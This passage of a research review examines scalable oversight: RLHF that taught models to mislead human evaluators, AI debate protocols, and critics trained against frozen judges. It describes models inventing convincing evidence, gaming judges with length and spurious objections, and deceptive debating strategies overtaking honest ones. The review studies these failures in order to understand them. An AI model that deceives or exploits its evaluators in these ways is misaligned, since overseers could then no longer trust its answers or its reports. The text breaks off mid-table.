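It is less clear that competition caused the dishonesty. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share with a given flaw, even if the flawed message always wins. Imitating the winners should therefore have raised the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation from 1.66% to no more than about 3.3%, but it reached 4.79%. Qwen's sales pitches also contained more misrepresentation after training, although they were hardly more popular. Training a model on its own output may make it less careful with facts, whichever messages it imitates. A control model trained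 on randomly chosen messages would help separate this effect from the audience's.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an older experiment with a more informative control. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write short programs. Correctness is known for both tasks. The reward for the reading task came from models of human judgements. The reward for programming came from passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

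People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and were paid more for judging correctly. Training made them approve the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly made the work more correct. When a model got a reading question wrong both before and after training, approval of its wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs that were wrong both times, approval rose from 30% to 48%. With the first reward model for reading, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

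The untrained reading model already made up evidence, but people often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant or that the model argued for both answers. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, stuck to one answer and made subtler errors about causes. Some of these changes look like improvements by the standards of an argument quality score. Sticking to one answer usually makes an argument better, for example, but here it also removed a clue that the answer was wrong.

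For the control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. The models became more accurate, and people approved wrong answers much less often than after the original training. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were the main cause of the misleading answers. But on the reading task, people often found the control model's arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so training did not encourage it to explain why that answer was right.

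## Does hearing both sides protect a judge from rhetoric?

No defence lawyer told the juror that the Old Bailey prosecutors were inventing evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving a persuasive AI system an opponent. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds as an empirical question for each setting.

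The claim does hold for some mathematical questions. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to a million. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge checks it. More generally, perfect debaters can lead a judge who only makes quick checks to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A single adviser can do this only for problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

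A debate about a count of primes ends with a step the judge never gets wrong, so eloquence can't make a false count win. A debate about the speed limit would end with a harder question, such as whether one year without a death in the next town shows that its lower limit works. A judge who gets that question wrong can pick the wrong winner even after a perfect debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

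The opponent may also fail to find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated" arguments, in which the opponent can only guess which step is wrong. Some debaters also believe the falsehood they defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that lying requires believing the claim is false, so whatever makes lying hard may not hinder a debater who is honestly mistaken.

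Even if the opponent finds the flaw, the judge can ignore it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on logical reasoning questions in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong winner. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

Early studies with human judges found few errors caused by rhetoric. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) attributed 8% of wrong verdicts in debates to rhetoric and style, and 38% to judges who overlooked a clear argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) blamed most errors on the debater defending the correct answer, mainly for choosing poor quotations. But researchers who read a transcript can easily miss the influence of style, since the judge may not have noticed it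 either.

### Adding rhetoric to one side

A more direct test is to change one side's style and see whether verdicts change. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with four short detective stories. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. One language model accuses his mother, who is guilty, and another accuses the quarterback of staging his own disappearance. Each side sets the scene, makes its case and rebuts the other's, using only facts from the story.

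The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four devices: logical fallacies, jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with what they heard first. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they were right.

People chose the first speaker's side 67% of the time when the first speaker used a rhetorical device and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The shift toward the side with the device is half of that difference, or about 8.5 percentage points, because the device moved votes toward the first speaker in one case and away in the other.

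| Device | Shift toward the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. The figure for extra length may reflect more than style, because the longer versions also contained an additional reason.

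Being right seems to have helped a speaker less than using a device. People chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it accused the culprit and 59% of the time when it accused an innocent suspect. They were therefore right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues report as an advantage for speaking first. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the same pattern could appear if two stories were easy and two were hard. The hard ones would be very hard, because the innocent suspect was always the one whom readers of the original story had suspected most.

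Six language models judged every rewritten debate before people did, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved toward the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what a persuader could achieve by testing drafts on model judges before showing one to a person. They are not the rate at which rhetoric sways people in ordinary debates.

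A bigger limitation is that the opponent never answered the rhetoric. The researchers left the other side's speeches as they were in the original debate, so nobody could point out a new fallacy or object to the jargon. They also had no one-sided version for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that hearing a second case doesn't remove the effect of rhetoric, but it can't show whether a second case reduces that effect or what difference a reply would make.

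Pointing out the rhetoric might help. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have named the side they had already rejected.

### Does debate make people more accurate?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured whether people ended up with the right answer, without manipulating the style of the arguments. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Each participant chose between two statements, read a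 debate of three short rounds, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy condition, participants could question a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while they became more confident.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The group started below 50%, so a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 people, and with so few, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Pooling all three groups gives a smaller gain, from about 48% to 59%, but the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

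Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so they had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also told some judges to adopt a false belief about the subject. Under that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, and Claude's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A judge that keeps the assigned belief may just be following instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how firmly models hold their own beliefs.

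### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when adding a critic helps a judge. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

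The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It penalises judges who approve everything. A judge who approved all of Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would be right about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The table shows how much better judges did with debate than with consultancy, and how often they checked the solution for themselves.

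| Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking occurred in the same three pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

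The checking may also be less independent than it looks, because the table counts it only for verdicts that turned out right. In a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic. If so, the judge's protection from rhetoric depends on the critic's honesty. A commenter on the post also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent in a debate.

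The follow-up adds mathematics problems, which give the clearest evidence here that a second voice can undo one-sided persuasion. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Judge | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence | With defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Hearing the proposer defend its solution made all three judges worse, mainly because they approved more wrong solutions. Hearing the critic as well reversed some or all of that decline, but only Qwen3.5-35B judged better with both sides than with the solution alone. On code and puzzles, the proposer's defence did little harm and sometimes helped.

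The forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a similar pattern for image classification. With the same judge throughout, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. Debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the judge's verdicts on several random parts of the image, so the opponent seemed to help more by limiting how much the judge was misled than by revealing new information.

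In the code and puzzle experiments, rebuttals gave no benefit beyond the critic's first statement. They may matter more for debaters trained with reinforcement learning, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra turn helped more when the judge was weak.

### How an average can hide the effect of style

Debate can make judges more accurate on average and still leave them swayed by style. Suppose people pick the right side 60% of the time when neither debater uses a rhetorical device, and using one makes a side 8.6 percentage points more likely to be picked. If one side uses a device in each debate, people will be right 68.6% of the time when it is the right side and 51.4% when it is the wrong side. If each case is equally common, the average is still 60%. If only the wrong side uses a device, accuracy falls to 51.4%.

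In Carro and colleagues' debates, the same model argued both sides under the same rules, so any advantage from style should mostly have cancelled out. Their result is good evidence that two equally eloquent advocates can help people find the truth. It doesn't conflict with the detective experiment, which deliberately gave one advocate different rhetoric.

Competition could make real debates more like the even case. If jargon wins votes, both sides will use it, and neither will gain much. The problem is devices that are more useful to the side that is wrong, such as obfuscated arguments and invented evidence. A debater with good evidence has less need to make any up.

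### Systematic errors and mixed juries

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that a judge's random errors should average out during training, so the concern is systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's emotions. A debater can learn to use jargon on a judge who always overrates it, but can't plan around a judge who occasionally misreads a transcript. Carro and colleagues describe *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), theoretical work which shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

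Voudouris and colleagues argue that what matters is the judge's lowest accuracy on any claim a debater could steer towards, which can be much lower than its average accuracy. Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in 100, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 200 unrelated claims to rest its case on. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An average accuracy of 99% may therefore not protect the judge from a debater that can find such a claim.

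One suggestion is that juries of varied judges could reduce the risk of being swayed by rhetoric. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. A jury can gain little when errors overlap, as *SLMJury* (2026) shows. In its test of model judges, the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

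Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% after the judges discussed the debate, a drop that could be chance. In panels of different models with different personas, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority on the uniform panels gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% versus 11.1%). The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

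Discussion among people added nothing. A confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time, compared with about 61% for individuals after reading a debate, so most of the improvement over their first answers came from reading the debate.

A varied jury also can't correct a bias that all its members share, and a larger jury can amplify it. If a rhetorical device gives one side of an evenly matched debate a 58.6% chance of winning each juror's vote, a majority of 11 independent jurors will choose that side about 72% of the time. Carro and colleagues' panels were not fully exposed to this risk, because their debaters argued assigned statements and couldn't search for weaknesses the jurors shared.

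## Does training AI systems to debate reward truth or the judge's weaknesses?

Most of the debates described so far were between models with no training in debate. Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate. Two copies of a model debate many times, and both learn from the judge's verdicts. Their answers should improve as long as telling the truth is the easiest way to win. But if the judge has a weakness that the models can exploit on every question, learning to do so may be easier than learning to answer correctly.

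### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Each debate has four steps:

1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short objection.
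3. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes for its answer, *r*, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored higher in each role. The judge is frozen, so it never learns from the debates, and a tactic that fools it once can keep fooling it.

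The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was then scoring a model that solved more of the problems than it could. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer. In its post about the paper, the team therefore accepts that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's answers improve.

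### Rewards that rise while judgement gets worse

To see whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here *a* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *b* the correct answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. In this made-up example, the generator gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to exploit the judge:

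| | a | b | c | d | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| After | 68 | 2 | 27 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Something similar happened when the team trained the generator without a critic. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

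With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.74% with the critic and 72.63% without. Training on the true answers, which serves as a rough ceiling, reached 77.30%. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap. That is about two more correct answers per 100 problems. The percentage is also uncertain, because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%.

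The steady accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers can find the peak only by checking against correct answers, and if they had those they wouldn't need the judge. Without a critic, a developer who trains for too long gets a worse model but a higher reward, so they can't detect the decline from the reward.

Slower training could explain part of the result. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so it had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses. However, when the team matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, both players seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. Accuracy stayed up after that, so slower training is probably not the whole explanation. A run without a critic at the same lower learning rate would be a better test.

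Two side experiments bear on argument quality scores more generally. In a preliminary test, the judge compared two solutions and the preferred one earned the reward, as in pairwise scoring of arguments. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster this way than when the judge saw one solution at a time. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at mathematics. The team suggests this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

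### A critic who never gains by agreeing

The rewards give the critic no reason to be fair. It gets nothing if all eight votes are for a correct solution, but 0.125 if it wins one vote with an invented objection. One of the prompts instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved like a critic instructed to attack.

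In early experiments with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. According to the team's post, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The main experiments capped objections at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised anything longer. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce debaters that exploit the judge. But a cap can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, which can take more than 150 words.

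Even with the cap, critics mixed real errors with quibbles and empty emphasis. To find out whether critics could do better, the team trained one using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own correct verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So a critic may be able to recognize a wrong solution and still struggle to convince this judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too random for the critic to learn from.

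*RLAC* (2025) has the critic name a specific fault, such as a test that a program will fail, and rewards the critic only if an external check confirms the fault. An unfounded objection therefore earns nothing. This works only for faults that can be checked outside the debate.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

The DeepMind experiment is good evidence that a critic can help a judge recognise true conclusions. It is much weaker evidence about soundness, because the judge was told to rule on the final answer. Under those instructions, a solution with a flawed step but the right answer should win against a critic who exposes the flaw. Likewise, a judge who thinks that lower speed limits make streets safer should accept the polished speed-limit argument despite its false-cause fallacy. The accuracy figures are also based only on final answers, as is the reward in the comparison run that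 trained on true answers.

This rule makes judging harder as well. If the critic points out a real mistake halfway through a solution, the judge can no longer trust the final answer. But the answer might still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem itself. A judge who ruled on the reasoning could stop at the mistake, much as the judge in the prime-counting debate only has to check one number.

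Answers and arguments diverged most in quality when the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training improved the answers while the arguments about them got worse. Critics relied heavily on false claims, and when the generator could reply, its rebuttals were more aggressive than its solutions. Yet the version with a rebuttal kept the weakened judge's verdicts most accurate and produced the most accurate generator. It came close to the accuracy that the normal judge achieved with a critic and no rebuttal.

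The team also told some generators to give incorrect answers, but training that rewarded correct answers still brought them to about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is a mild test, because a model may abandon an instruction to be wrong more easily than a tendency to be wrong that it learned in training.

### Why did another critic do more damage?

A similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. Kenton and colleagues write that the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Carro and colleagues cite both experiments and conclude that debate training is promising but that preventing judge exploitation is still an open problem.

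A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because the generator learns from differences in reward. Suppose 80% of its solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 82% of the time. If the critic's harsh objections lower these acceptance rates to 40% and 5%, the judge is right only 51% of the time. But a correct solution still receives 0.35 more reward than a wrong one on average, compared with 0.40 before, so the reward for being correct is almost as strong an incentive.

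The two experiments differed in at least three ways that could explain why one critic did more damage:

- **The problems.** Wells's team used an easier set that their model, Qwen3-30B, could already mostly solve. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find. DeepMind's generator started out solving less than 67% of its problems.
- **Room to reason.** Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was a way of making the easy problems harder. Finding a real error takes more thought than inventing one, so this may have pushed the critic towards spurious objections. DeepMind's critic could reason in private for as long as it liked.
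- **Length of objections.** DeepMind capped them at 150 words or fewer, after seeing what happened without a cap.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which mattered most. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because DeepMind's critics exploited the judge too when their critiques had no length limit.

Very weak debaters may not even get this far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on a related game, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

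### Does the critic need training at all?

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training by selecting among ready-made arguments, which is cheaper. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The team then calculated which solutions would win if the generator picked its best from a given number of random draws. With ten draws from a pool of 50, the chance of picking the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is

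(k/50)¹⁰ − ((k − 1)/50)¹⁰

so the top-ranked solution wins about 18% of the time. More draws put more pressure on the judge, as longer training would.

Without a critic, this pressure made the programming solutions more convincing but less accurate, though it made the puzzle solutions about 20 points more accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the decline in programming. Choosing the critic's strongest critiques added almost nothing on average, but it helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting for persuasive critiques made the results worse. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

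In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found instead that a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. *RLAC* also found that critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. One likely reason for the difference is that selection can only choose among outputs a model already produces. Over a long training run, a generator can develop new habits that work on many problems, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such habits, and that it tested too few problems to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

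### When more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

The best-known evidence that persuasion can help a judge reach the truth comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

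More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76%. With a single adviser, human judges were right 78% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 54%.

The researchers explain this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure skill. If a debater has a rating of *C* when defending the correct answer and *W* when defending the wrong one, then in a debate between two copies of it

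P(correct side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

Suppose *C* is 100 points above *W*, so the correct side wins 64% of the time. If selection for persuasiveness raises both ratings by 100 points, that win rate stays the same. If it raises *C* by 150 and *W* by 50, the correct side wins 76% of the time. In the experiment the gap widened, probably because debaters could find good quotations more easily for the correct answer.

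The previous result came from selection rather than training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate the same kind of question. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, and the trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Training single advisers to persuade did not make the judge more accurate, and these advisers tended to quote less and repeat themselves more.

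The single advisers also seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge. When a second model judged the same advisers, their win rates correlated at only 0.51 with those from the first judge, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

To find out what made debate work, Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge read:

| What the judge read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68 |
| An adviser for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
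| An adviser for each side, read together | 75 |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. Debates with no chance to reply were just as accurate as those with one. Hardly any of the benefit seems to have come from refutation, which fits poorly with the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### Strategies bred to win

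Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, make a stronger claim for persuasion. They wrote 35 short debating instructions in seven styles, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. They had a model debate under each instruction, discarded the worse half, and had another model write variations on the rest. After repeating this for 20 rounds, they compared instructions selected for winning debates with pairs of instructions selected for leading the judge to the right answer.

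They measured the generalisation gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection minus its accuracy on new ones. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the smallest and largest sets of questions.

| Model size | Selected for persuasion, 3 questions | Selected for accuracy, 3 questions | Selected for persuasion, 100 questions | Selected for accuracy, 100 questions |
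|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.27 | 11.67 | −0.37 | 0.22 |
| 32 billion | 1.52 | 3.33 | −0.29 | −1.90 |
| 72 billion | −7.11 | 2.59 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

The figure for persuasion was lower in 10 of the 12 conditions. The headline difference of 13.94 points comes from the smallest model with three questions.

We should expect a gap like this even if persuasion doesn't improve reasoning. Suppose 35 strategies all lead the judge to the right answer 60% of the time. On three questions, seven or eight will get a perfect score by luck. Selecting those gives 100% accuracy on those three questions and 60% on new ones, a gap of 40 points. Selecting for persuasion doesn't use the correct answers, so it shouldn't favour strategies that got lucky.

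Accuracy on new questions is therefore more informative. Reedi and colleagues report that selecting for persuasion often matched or beat selecting for accuracy on this measure. This is useful because someone without an answer key might lose little accuracy by selecting for persuasion. But in the run they show in detail, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two rounds. They warn against using persuasion as the only goal, since it can reward deception.

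### What these successes had in common

In all three reading experiments, the answer was in a text that both debaters could quote. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. The Old Bailey prosecutors similarly invented evidence. Each debater also faced an opponent of similar ability who had read the same text, and all three studies limited how much the debaters could write or how many turns they had.

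The benefits may not extend far beyond such tasks. Arnesen and colleagues note that an earlier Google DeepMind study found similar results for reading comprehension but not for other kinds of question. The mathematics experiment had no text to quote, but a judge can check a calculation step by step, and every problem had one correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

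## How can a scorer be tested for sensitivity to soundness?

Arguments about speed limits have no established correct scores, but a researcher can take a good argument and make it less sound. The altered version should then score lower than the original.

Such pairs are a type of contrast set, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed for language tests in general in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They were concerned that test items usually come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. In one dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears when the first sentence implies the second, so a model can gain points by ruling out implication whenever it sees the word. To make a contrast set, a specialist makes small changes to a test item, altering the right answer but leaving most of the quirks in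 place. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets the original and every changed version right.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested did worse on all ten contrast sets than on the original test sets. On film reviews, a model's accuracy at telling positive from negative fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the changed ones, and it got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time. People did about equally well on the original and changed reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the changed ones weren't just harder. One of the ten datasets contains reasons for and against claims, but the model only has to say which side a reason takes, and even a bad reason can clearly take a side.

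### Breaking one link

For an argument quality score, the edit should break one inference or premise and keep the topic, stance, length and tone. Here is a sound argument, followed by a flawed version:

> Last year the county lowered the speed limit on 40 streets picked by lottery from a map. Injuries on those streets have since fallen by a third, while injuries on its other streets have hardly changed. The lower limit has probably made those 40 streets safer.

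> Last year the county lowered the speed limit on 40 streets where injuries had recently spiked. Injuries on those streets have since fallen by a third, while injuries on its other streets have hardly changed. The lower limit has probably made those 40 streets safer.

Both versions have 46 words, and all the premises could be true in both. With a lottery, the two groups of streets were probably already similar, so the lower limit is a good explanation for the difference. Without one, the fall in injuries is much weaker evidence that the limit worked. Streets that have just had a spike in injuries tend to improve even if nobody does anything, because part of the spike was bad luck.

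People then have to confirm that the edit made the argument worse, because some edits don't. For example, the plain speed-limit argument says that most drivers slow down at least a little "when a speed limit drops". Changing this to "when a school bus stops" removes the only premise that connects the limit to drivers' speed, but most readers know that drivers respond to speed limits and would fill in the premise themselves. In *Mind the Gap* (2023), annotators read learners' arguments with one sentence removed and said whether the remaining premises gave less reason to accept the conclusion. This was meant to help software find and fill gaps in arguments, but the same question would work for a contrast set.

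The people who confirm the edits also need to know more than a typical rater. Many crowd workers would miss the problem with the spike in injuries, which is part of the reason to test scorers on it. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the specialists who designed a dataset make the edits themselves.

### A two-by-two audit

Pairs with the same style are only half of a good test, because in practice scorers also compare plain arguments with polished ones. A fuller audit uses four versions of each argument: sound and flawed, each in plain and polished wording. Suppose a scorer gives these average scores out of 10, which are invented for illustration:

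| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Flawed | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The effect of soundness is the average gap between the rows, and the effect of polish is the average gap between the columns:

soundness effect = ((6.0 − 5.0) + (7.0 − 6.5)) / 2 = 0.75

polish effect = ((7.0 − 6.0) + (6.5 − 5.0)) / 2 = 1.25

This scorer would get a perfect score on a test that used only matched pairs, because it rates the sound version higher both when the two versions are plain and when they are polished. But it rates the flawed polished version half a point higher than the sound plain one. This comparison matters because anyone with a weak argument can polish it.

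The table also shows that polish halves the penalty for the flaw, from 1.0 to 0.5. If every writer used polish, flawed arguments would therefore be harder to distinguish from sound ones. A fixed bonus for polish would not affect the ranking in that case, because every argument would receive it.

A more serious flaw would raise the soundness effect, and a lighter polish would lower the polish effect, so a ratio of 1.25 to 0.75 depends on the edits as well as the scorer. The audit is more useful for comparing several scorers on the same texts, or for counting how often a flawed, polished version scores higher than a sound, plain one.

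### The nearest existing tests

Nobody seems to have published an audit like this for argument quality scores, or even a simple contrast set. The closest equivalent for reward models is the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which three of the reward models tested scored the right response higher.

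| Reward model | Right response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
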